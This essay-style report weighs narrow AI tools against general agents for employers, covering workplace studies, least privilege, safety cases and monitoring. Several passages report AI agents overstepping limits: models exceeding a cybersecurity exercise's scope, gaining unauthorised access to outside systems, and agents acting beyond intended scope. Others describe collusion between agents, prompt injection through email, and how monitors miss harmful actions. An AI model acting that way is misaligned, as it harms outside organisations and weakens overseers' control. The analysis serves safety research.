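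Employees also used general models to make narrow tools for themselves. The researchers could classify about 100 pieces of software that staff had built with AI. Around 80% automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes or chasing documents, and the rest replaced existing software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed before, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that it was written in Python.

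Many of these are exactly the side tasks that premise 4 assumes narrow tools can't cover cheaply. They are closer to what Drexler expected, which was that AI would develop a new service whenever someone needed one. The remaining difficulty is maintenance. Huxiu reports that the operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out the costs. A firm with hundreds of home-made tools might eventually find it simpler to give the same tasks to a general agent.

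AI also created new work. Employees at one business complained about "Claude grenades", long AI-generated messages that take seconds to send and much longer to understand. In one case, someone sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. An employer who counts only the time the sender saves will overestimate the benefit.

#### Anthropic's own staff

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's hiring, output and use of Claude. By August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring more productive people.

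Human attention had become the bottleneck. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of Claude session time waiting for a person. Even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees had begun to build tools for monitoring agents, and the share of their Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

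By Amdahl's law, if people account for 80% of the time a session takes, agents that work twice as fast shorten it by only 10%, while halving the time people take to respond shortens it by 40%. A firm in this position has a strong reason to give agents more autonomy by letting them continue without asking. That reason would be just as strong if each agent did only one kind of work.

It may also be weaker than the 80% figure suggests. Hochstein (*Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026) notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Employers don't pay an agent wages while it waits overnight for an answer, so the delay hurts the business only if someone needs the result sooner.

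Jobs at Anthropic changed quickly. In the spring of 2026, a product design team handed over to AI its work writing short pieces of text for the company's website, and the company moved the team to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. People also spent more time coordinating. The median employee's time in meetings rose by 20% in a year, partly because the company grew.

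The share of junior people among technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. When hiring, managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on specific technical expertise. The shares don't show how many junior people the company employed, and a fast-growing company might have wanted more experienced staff even without AI.

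Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents, its staff know them well, and it was growing fast enough to find new work for people whose tasks it had automated. It also has an interest in showing that its product changes how companies work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study, at a time when Anthropic could have listed on the stock market within weeks. Other employers may adopt agents more slowly and have fewer vacancies for the people affected.

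#### Freelance projects

Freelance work can change faster than employment because clients decide which tasks to combine each time they post a project. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, compared AI-related projects on Upwork with other projects. They counted a project as AI-related if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted AI output improved.

AI-related projects contained slightly more tasks than other projects, 3.35 on average compared with 3.19. They differed more in which tasks clients combined. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in AI-related projects were uncommon, meaning they had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other projects. An AI-related project might, for example, combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics.

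Budgets for fixed-price AI-related projects were about 52% higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41% more hours in their first 90 days. Clients therefore seem to have spent more mostly because they bought more work, rather than because they paid higher rates. If AI had only removed tasks from these projects, one might have expected them to shrink.

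Work that was easy to separate from the rest of a job did less well. Postings for content writing, a common use of ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Postings for video and animation, a less common use, gained about a third relative to the rest of the market. But this pattern held for only 43 of the 63 categories, so clients weren't simply replacing freelancers wherever they could use a chatbot.

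The comparison is descriptive, so it can't show that AI caused clients to redesign their projects. Many AI-related projects exist only because someone wants to build an AI product, and a client who wants a chatbot connected to an app will request tasks that few people combined before. This is less of a problem because nearly all the uncommon pairs consisted of two tasks that were each familiar on their own. The data also leave out any client who gave the whole project to an AI agent and never posted it, the behavior that the argument for general agents predicts.

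### How the findings bear on general agents

The table sorts the main findings by whether they support a push towards general agents, show jobs being redesigned, or fit both explanations.

| Finding | What it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who weren't programmers built their own software with AI (Anthropic) | General models, but used to make narrow tools | The company interviewed its own customers |
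| Agents spend much of their time waiting for people (Wilmers and colleagues) | More autonomy, which need not mean more generality | One unusual company, and waiting may cost little |
| Firms gained from AI that affected only some tasks (Hampole and colleagues) | Partial automation and redesign | Large firms, before general agents existed |
| Employers moved people to bottlenecks or widened their roles (Anthropic) | Redesign | Managers described their own decisions |
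| AI-related freelance projects combine unusual tasks (Chin and colleagues) | Redesign | Excludes projects that clients gave entirely to AI |
| AI spread across a job reduces employment more than AI concentrated in a few tasks (Hampole and colleagues) | Fits both | Measures employment, not which system earns the firm more |
| Exposure to agents predicts fewer job postings (Borri and colleagues) | Fits both | Counts narrow and general agents alike |
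| Businesses hire less but rarely dismiss people (Anthropic) | Fits both | Sharing out work and slowly replacing roles look the same |

Redesigning jobs has the most direct support, because several sources describe employers doing it. None describes an employer that automated part of a job with narrow tools, found the saving disappointing and then bought a general agent to do the rest. The reduction in hiring could be an early stage of that process, since a firm that intends to replace a role might start by not filling vacancies. It could equally be happening because workers use AI to do their former colleagues' tasks.

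The small number of whole-role replacements is only weak evidence against the argument, because AI couldn't reliably do most whole roles during the periods these studies cover. The ORGWorld results suggest that it still can't. A better test would compare employers with similar jobs after AI had become good enough to do all the tasks in those jobs. Some employers would use one general agent and others several narrow tools, and the test would measure how much work each group still paid people to do.

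## The safety argument for scoped AI

The safety argument for scoped AI is about the harm that narrow tools and general agents could cause, whereas an employer choosing between them will mostly compare their costs and capabilities. The argument has four premises.

A. A system that lacks certain abilities or access can't cause harms that require them.

B. People can specify and test a limited task more fully than an open-ended job.

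C. When a limited system fails, the damage stays local.

D. A system is easier to oversee when its normal behaviour is narrow.

Conclusion: a system limited to particular tasks is safer than one that can do, and has access to, everything a job might involve.

### Harms that a system can't cause

Premise A is true almost by definition. A program that can only read and write a surgery's calendar can't send a patient's test results to the wrong person. In practice, though, someone has to work out which abilities a harm requires and show that the system lacks them.

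*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines the worst case, in which people permanently lose control of an AI system. It argues that a system needs three properties to pose this danger. The system must be intelligent, meaning able to acquire and use knowledge. It must have affordances, the actions it can take in the world, which are close to what this report calls permissions. And it must be goal-directed, as a chess program is in playing to win. Removing any one of these properties would prevent most of the ways in which people could lose control.

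A developer can limit a system's intelligence by training it for a single field. Systems that predict protein structures can outperform general models at this, but they probably don't know enough about the rest of the world to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a general AI without goals could generate the training examples for such a system. The developer would choose a field that doesn't teach the system persuasion or hacking. The developer could also limit the system's affordances, for example by letting it operate only the equipment in a drug discovery laboratory.

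A recent test shows how much access can matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests but no longer is. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models, so ordinary customers would probably have a different experience. But the model couldn't have affected those people without an outside connection.

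However, a narrow system can be dangerous in its own field. An AI that only authorises repeat prescriptions could poison a patient even if it had no information about the wider world. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for specialised AI but gives a similar warning about recommendation algorithms. These only suggest content, yet they can threaten a democracy if people act on the hate speech they amplify. Premise A therefore does not rule out harms that come from the task itself, which are probably the ones a surgery should worry about most.

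### Specifying and testing a task

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few tasks, however complicated it is inside. Engineers can test such a system on its own and sometimes prove it works correctly. One example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it.

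A surgery could write a fairly complete specification for a booking tool. The tool must never put two patients in one slot, offer a time when the doctor is away, or cancel an appointment without a request. The surgery could then test it on realistic bookings. If the tool's true failure rate is $p$, it passes all $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p\approx 3/n$, so a tool that passes all of 3,000 tests very probably fails less than 0.1% of the time.

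If success at one task didn't help predict success at the others, a general agent that did 40 tasks would need 3,000 tests for each, or 120,000 in total. Even then, the surgery wouldn't have tested the 780 pairs of tasks that might interfere with each other. It would also struggle to find realistic tests for the rarer tasks. A task that comes up 48 times a year would take more than 60 years to produce 3,000 real cases.

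But a single task can also be very hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give drafting emails and translating as examples. Judging how urgently a caller needs a doctor is one task, but nobody could write down every correct answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that a foolproof safety rule might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours, so developers have to accept less than a guarantee. Aviation accepts a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can yet measure the risks of AI that precisely.

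A tool can also meet its specification and still cause harm. Suppose a patient rings to cancel tomorrow's appointment because their chest hurts too much to travel. A booking tool that cancels the appointment has met its specification and would pass a test of its bookings. A general model would be more likely to recognise an emergency, because it has learned about much more than bookings.

There are good reasons to expect general models to handle unusual situations better. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems benefit greatly from learning many kinds of task, partly because they can then reason by analogy between fields. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss a statistical reason called Stein's paradox, which is that someone estimating three or more quantities can reduce the expected total error by using all the data together, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that this ignores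 the amount of computing required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Private or malicious material is harder to find and remove in the large, varied datasets that developers use to train general models.

The surgery could set its booking tool to pass any call that mentions a symptom to a member of staff. This would probably deal with the chest pain call, but the surgery would still need someone to take it. Mistakes are easier to find in a narrow system, but they aren't necessarily less common.

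### Keeping failures local

Security engineers try to give each part of a system only the access it needs for its work, a principle known as least privilege. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that an AI model in use should typically have access to its input data and the hardware it runs on, but not to the internet, the file system or the webcam. These restrictions limit the damage if the model has a fault or an attacker takes it over.

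Separate tools also tend to fail at different times. Suppose a surgery has ten tools that each fail independently on 1% of days. At least one fails on about 10% of days, but nearly always only one, and the staff can do its work by hand. A general agent that fails on 1% of days disrupts work less often, but all ten tasks stop at once. The average number of failed tasks is the same either way. The surgery may still prefer the ten tools, because it can cope with frequent small failures more easily than with an occasional large one.

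The calculation assumes that the tools fail independently, but tools from different suppliers may run on the same foundation model or cloud service. A bad update to a shared model could break all ten at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on Microsoft's cloud that compromised several American institutions. They think it may also have endangered all of Microsoft's other customers, even those who used only some of its services.

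Connecting tools also combines their permissions. Suppose a doctor's surgery has one tool that summarises patients' records and another that emails whatever text it receives. Neither can leak a record alone, but if the surgery connects them, a mistake by the first could send a patient's history to a stranger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that a module with few privileges can still be very dangerous if nothing checks its output before other modules or people use it.

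Bengio and colleagues raise a more speculative problem for any large collection of narrow agents, including the AI services that Drexler proposed. If two agents could achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, they would have a rational reason to do so, even if nobody had programmed them to. An agent skilled at persuasion and another skilled at hacking might together have the abilities that their developers had tried to keep out of any one system. A narrow agent might also find a way to create a more capable version of itself. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider narrow agents less safe than AI with no goals. They propose building such a system, Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely an answer is to be true instead of acting.

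Collusion requires agents that have their own goals and can recognise an opportunity to cooperate, so a scheduling tool is unlikely to collude. Mistakes can pass from one tool to the next even when neither condition is met, so they are the more pressing risk for most employers today.

### Overseeing narrow behaviour

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agents that only carry out a predefined workflow may need minimal oversight, while those that act independently may need more rigorous checks and monitoring. One reason is that unusual actions are easier to spot when an agent's normal actions are all alike.

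Suppose that a booking tool and a general agent each take 10,000 actions, including one harmful one, and that an automated monitor has a 90% chance of catching the harmful action. The tool's ordinary actions are so similar that the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of them. The agent's ordinary actions vary much more, so the monitor wrongly flags 5%. Staff then review about 11 alerts for the tool and about 500 for the agent, and they are probably more likely to overlook the harmful action among the 500.

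*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found no further incidents as serious as the first four. The search would have been much simpler for a system that never had a legitimate reason to use the internet, since any contact with an outside address would have been a warning sign.

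Watching each tool separately can miss failures that occur between them. Suppose a letter-writing tool reports that it has sent a referral, and a records tool closes the patient's request, but the letter never left the surgery. Both logs would look normal. With 40 tools, the staff would have 40 simple logs, and perhaps none that covered a patient's whole case. A general agent's log would be harder to read but might contain the whole case. Premise D is therefore most convincing for a tool that works mostly independently of other tools.

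### Limits on ability and limits on permissions

Many narrow products now run on general models, so their permissions are much more limited than their abilities. Limits on permissions and limits on abilities support the safety argument's premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Limits on ability | Limits on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A. A system can't cause harms that require what it lacks | Strong support, if tests can show that the ability is missing | Strong support for as long as the limits are in place |
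| B. A limited task is easier to specify and test | Strong support, because there is less behaviour to test | Some support, because people can check the list of permitted actions but not how a general model will choose between them |
| C. Failures stay local | Some support, but a tool can pass its mistakes to others | Strong support, unless connections between tools combine their permissions |
| D. Narrow behaviour is easier to oversee | Strong support, because the system does few kinds of thing | Some support, because attempts to exceed the limits stand out but the permitted behaviour may still vary |

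Permissions are easier to inspect than abilities. A surgery can list the accounts an agent can open, but it can only infer that an agent lacks an ability from failed tests, which may be poor. However, a mistake can quickly undo a limit on permissions. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them. A system that couldn't break into computers would have done less harm with the same connection.

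### Tegmark's case for tool AI

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, applies this kind of reasoning to AI development as a whole. At a conference in Lisbon in November 2024, he argued that people can have an inspiring future with "tool AI" as long as they don't build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans and can do virtually all tasks. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he called such intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

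Tegmark thinks AI systems are dangerous partly because they now have goals of their own. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental agents had hacked into other companies during a test, he described systems that can "actively go out and pursue" such goals. He also called the agent a "canary in the coal mine" (Democracy Now!, *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues based their three properties partly on Tegmark's work. Both proposals would allow AI to be very capable in some respects as long as it doesn't combine everything that makes an agent dangerous.

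In *Etzioni on AI*, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni (2026) recounts a debate in which he and his opponent disagreed over whether the OpenAI incident was a case of rogue AI or human error. But both agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need. This principle, known as least privilege, limits the damage an agent can do, whether it has harmful goals or someone has set it up badly.

A tool in this sense can be general. Keep The Future Human, a related proposal, would allow quite general and powerful systems if people had guaranteed control over them. Developers could combine many components, none of them close to general intelligence, into a system that is general as a whole. Such a system could in principle do most of a receptionist's job. The proposal depends on people being able to monitor and understand how the components work together, which is where premises C and D are weakest.

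Tegmark's claim that general intelligence is unnecessary is most plausible for goals such as curing diseases, where a specialised system might do the work very well. It is less plausible for automating a whole job, because if the argument about bundled tasks is right, an employer with a collection of excellent tools could still have to pay a full wage.

### Why an open-ended job is harder to argue for

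A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and lists the assumptions. Part of the safety case for a tool that books routine appointments at one surgery might look like this.

| Possible harm | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients arrive for the same slot | The calendar rejects a second booking | Tests of the calendar software |
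| A seriously ill patient waits too long | The tool passes any call that mentions a symptom to staff | Trials with recorded calls |
| A stranger learns about a patient's test results | The tool can't open the results | The list of its permissions |

A reviewer could question any row or point out a missing one. For example, the trials might have included too few callers with strong accents. But the surgery could probably complete the list, because the tool does only one thing in one place.

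If the agent's stated use is "whatever the receptionist would do", the surgery can't list in advance all the harms that might be involved, because side tasks are irregular and poorly recorded. Whenever the agent takes on a task that the safety case doesn't mention, the surgery is relying on an argument that doesn't cover it. Each new task may also change the setting, since the agent may need access to another set of records.

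Anthropic has tried to make similar arguments for its general models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and later models only within a specified scope.

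Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. This second claim is much harder to support for a general model than for a booking tool. The report makes the problem more manageable by considering only catastrophic harm. It doesn't try to show that Claude would handle a surgery's prescriptions safely, so an employer would still need a separate safety case.

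The law doesn't always favour the system with the simpler safety case. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on eyes.

### Safety that rests on missing abilities

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" previously (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out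 misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Their review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions.

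This is premise A applied to a general model, since the model can't cause a catastrophe that requires abilities it doesn't have. But nobody chose this limit, and developers are working hard to remove it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1% chance that it is able to succeed, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is

$$0.01\times0.01\times0.5=0.005\%.$$

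If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to succeed and nothing else changes, the risk is 50 times as high. To bring the risk back down, the developer would need safeguards that fail only 1% of the time. The figures are invented, but they show why safeguards that seem good enough for today's models may not be good enough for the next ones.

It is also getting harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, because evidence from outside Anthropic's report showed that the model couldn't automate this work in key domains. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate cutting-edge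 research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

When a doctor's surgery uses a booking product that runs on a general model, the supplier could switch to a newer model without the surgery noticing, and the product might become better at hacking. Even if its permissions stayed the same and it still couldn't open patients' test results, the new model might be able to do more harm with the access the product already had. A tool trained only to book appointments doesn't become better at hacking when a developer releases a new general model.

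## General models under narrow permissions

An employer can deploy a general model but limit which tools and data it can use, how long its access lasts and what it may do without approval. This is a compromise between a single-task tool and an agent with access to everything. Even then, an agent that covers the whole bundle of tasks may end up with nearly as much access as the worker it replaces.

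### How side tasks add up to broad access

Suppose a surgery starts with an AI receptionist that answers the phone and books appointments, then gives it three side tasks, one at a time.

| Task | Access it needs | Risk from this access alone | New risk in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking appointments | Telephone line and calendar | It cancels the wrong appointment | – |
| Answering email | Inbox, with permission to send | It gives a patient wrong information | Instructions hidden in an email lead it to cancel appointments |
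| Answering questions about results and updating contact details | Patient records | It enters a wrong address | It tells a stranger about a patient's test results |
| Refunding fees, such as for travel vaccinations | The surgery's payment account | It refunds the wrong amount | Someone changes a patient's details by email, then claims that patient's refund |

The fraud in the last row requires access to email, records and payments, and each step would look like ordinary work. A manager who considered each permission separately could easily miss the risk. Combinations also increase faster than permissions, since four kinds of access make six pairs and five make ten. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends writing permission rules as code so that an organisation can check the combined effect of many permissions before it deploys an agent.

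Email is particularly risky because strangers can use it to send text to the agent, and the agent can use it to send out the surgery's information. A stranger's email may contain hidden instructions for the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that an agent can act on such instructions only if it has the tools to do so. An attacker would gain little from an agent that could read emails but couldn't send them, open records or make payments.

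The surgery can also make each permission narrower. With 8,000 patients, an agent that can open any record could in principle leak all 8,000, while one that can open only the current caller's record, and only until the call ends, could leak one record per call. A limit of £50 per refund and five refunds a day would cap the loss from fraud at £250 a day. Paying refunds only to the card the patient originally used would stop the fraud in the table.

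These limits work best when ordinary software enforces them. If the model decides whether a caller is the patient, a convincing impostor can get past the limit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users couldn't always control these guardrails. Fixed limits can also fail. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that misconfiguration had defeated them in several tests.

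### The price of scope

The price of scope is the value of the side tasks that an employer leaves to people, plus the cost of handing work over to them. The value of a side task here is what the employer would save if the agent did it. If people keep a set of tasks $L$, which take $\ell_i$ hours a day at an hourly wage $w$, and the agent could do the same work for $c$ per hour replaced, the price is

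$$P=\sum_{i\in L}(w-c)\,\ell_i+wN\tau,$$

where $N$ is the number of handovers a day and $\tau$ is the staff time that each one takes, in hours.

In this invented example, a receptionist earns £15 an hour and spends five hours a day on calls and bookings, an hour on email, an hour and a half on records and half an hour on refunds. The agent does all of this equally well for £2 per hour of work replaced. Each day, 26 callers turn out to need something from their records and four want a refund. If the agent can't help, a member of staff spends two minutes finding out what the caller wants, which costs 50p.

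| What the agent can use | Hours left to people | Value of those tasks | Cost of handovers | Price of scope per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 3 | £39 | £15 | £54 |
| Calendar and email | 2 | £26 | £15 | £41 |
| Calendar, email and records | 0.5 | £6.50 | £2 | £8.50 |
| Calendar, email, records and payments | 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Access to records is worth £32.50 a day, or about £8,100 over 250 working days. If a serious leak would cost the surgery £50,000, giving the agent this access pays only if it raises the annual chance of a leak by less than about 16 percentage points. That limit seems easy to meet, but it leaves out the losses of patients whose records leaked.

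The table also assumes that the surgery can pay people for exactly the hours it needs, as a group of surgeries with a shared office might. If a lone surgery keeps refunds away from the agent and has to employ a receptionist all day to process them, it would pay £135 a day for the receptionist and the agent, compared with £16 for an agent that did everything. The price of scope would then be £119 a day rather than the £8.50 in the table. But if the surgery needs someone at the desk anyway to greet visitors and receive samples, that person can process the refunds in quiet moments, and the price is roughly zero.

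Requiring a person to approve the agent's work on a task can cost less than taking the task away from the agent. Suppose the agent prepares ten refunds a day and the practice manager, who earns £30 an hour, spends half a minute approving each one. The approvals cost £2.50 a day, about 2% of the £119. A person stays in charge of the riskiest action, and the lone surgery no longer needs a receptionist for refunds.

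This works only if approvals are rare. If the manager also had to approve 200 emails and bookings a day, it would take 100 minutes and cost £50, and the manager would probably stop reading them carefully. Wang and colleagues, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), reviewed 59 papers and 21 commercial systems and argued that current permission systems leave users caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a firm that reviews every AI action either to start approving everything automatically or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They suggest other controls, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions. For example, the surgery could hold each refund for a day so that the manager could cancel any suspicious ones.

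### The incentive across a whole economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures. In "Tool World", AI helps people produce goods and ideas but can't replace them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do the work themselves, and their number grows with investment in computing. Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions each time.

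On average, the economy grew by 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was only 2.6 points because explosive growth in some simulations raised the average. By 2045 the average Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large as its Tool World equivalent, but at the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0% it would be only about 65% larger.

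The model assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of autonomous agents and that the transition causes no disruption. It also limits Tool World by the size of the human population, which is why Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World "unsurprising". The results therefore measure an incentive to build agents, not the net benefit of having them. They are also sensitive to the assumption that each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, and perhaps ten times as productive.

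In the simulations, agents added little to growth when they made up less than a quarter of researchers, and much more when they made up over 90%. This resembles premise 2 on the scale of a whole economy, since most of the gain comes from removing the last human bottlenecks. However, the AI in Tool World has narrow abilities and also lacks autonomy. A general agent that handles a surgery's email and records but needs approval for refunds belongs to neither world, so the 3.8 points don't measure the effect of limiting permissions.

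Sytsma also estimates how much Tool World's unmodeled benefits, such as greater safety, would have to be worth to offset its slower growth. Through 2045, the answer is 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual output, depending on how averse to risk society is. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma considers the first range fairly modest next to the possibility of a catastrophe. A single firm would weigh this differently, because it would bear the full loss from limiting its own agents' scope, while most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to others.

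### Why employers limit agents without being told to

Firms nevertheless have selfish reasons to limit what agents do, and reliability seems to be the main one. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed or were piloting agents, and surveyed people responsible for 86 such systems. Of the 20 teams, 17 used proprietary frontier models, but 16 made the agent follow a structured workflow instead of planning freely. One team's agent helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each step.

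In practice, teams compromise by giving general models narrow permissions. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some teams let agents read information but not change it, or gave them only the access that the user already had. Asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and only 17% chose compliance. The data were collected from April to November 2025, largely through the researchers' professional networks. Newer models are more reliable, so firms may have relaxed limits that they set because earlier models were unreliable.

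Liability might be a more lasting reason to keep permissions narrow. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, had four language models score 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a mistake could cause. However capable AI is, an activity's automation score can't exceed 0.3 out of 1 if a mistake could lead to serious litigation, and it is 0 if a mistake could injure or kill someone. Each task gets the score of its least automatable activity, and each occupation gets the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

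Only 4.4% of the 923 occupations scored 0.6 or more. Receptionists and information clerks were among them, at 0.64, but a medical receptionist's work could score very differently. If finding an appointment slot and writing a note each score 1, but judging how urgently the caller needs a doctor scores 0, a task that includes all three scores 0. A surgery might let the agent do the first two and leave the third to a person.

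Gao and Huang chose the thresholds instead of measuring them, so their model can't show how much liability restrains firms. When they tried looser and stricter thresholds, the scores changed but the ranking of occupations barely did. A smaller part of the study offers some direct evidence. On activities where the language models disagreed about the risk, experts in law, ethics and management rated it at 2.86 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. The people who would have to answer for a mistake may therefore be more cautious than the technology's abilities alone would suggest.

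Professional licensing mainly limits an agent's authority. For example, an agent can prepare a repeat prescription even if it isn't allowed to sign it. The signing rule gives the surgery a reason to keep a clinician involved, but not necessarily a receptionist. Licensing does little to restrict what the agent can read, because the agent needs the patient's record to prepare the prescription.

Security also gives employers a reason to restrict data and tools. Teleport (2026), a company that sells access controls, interviewed 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Firms that gave AI systems excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that enforced least privilege. Teleport benefits from this finding, and careful firms probably differ from careless ones in other ways, so better permissions may explain only part of the gap.

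The cost of connecting systems can also discourage broad access. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), setting up a typical agent's credentials takes one to ten days of engineering at 43% of organisations. Five days at £400 a day would cost £2,000, nearly all of the roughly £2,100 the surgery would save in a year by letting the agent pay refunds. But cost can sometimes lead to broader access, because letting an agent use an employee's existing login may be quicker than designing a limited account.

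Narayanan and Kapoor think such pressures will slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes are serious. They studied about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models are harder to test for every situation. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

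They accept that competition has often made industries such as steamboats and meatpacking less safe when firms could pass the cost of accidents to others. Their more hopeful example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and did better commercially. However, Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence, so the example supports regulation as much as market pressure. A surgery will similarly limit its agent most carefully where it pays for the mistakes itself. The surgery would notice a false refund in its accounts, but might never learn that the agent had told a caller about someone else's test results.

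### What access firms give agents

In 2026, many firms gave agents considerable authority before they had good ways to supervise them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% could audit every action. In a December survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026). These findings are hard to reconcile with the expectation that firms will keep AI away from consequential decisions, although a "material" decision is not necessarily dangerous.

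Managers may not know how much access their agents have. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) describes a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, which the security company Cequence commissioned. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% had done the work to make sure. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 65% of enterprises in the same survey had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, which could mean anything from a harmless extra search to a serious breach.

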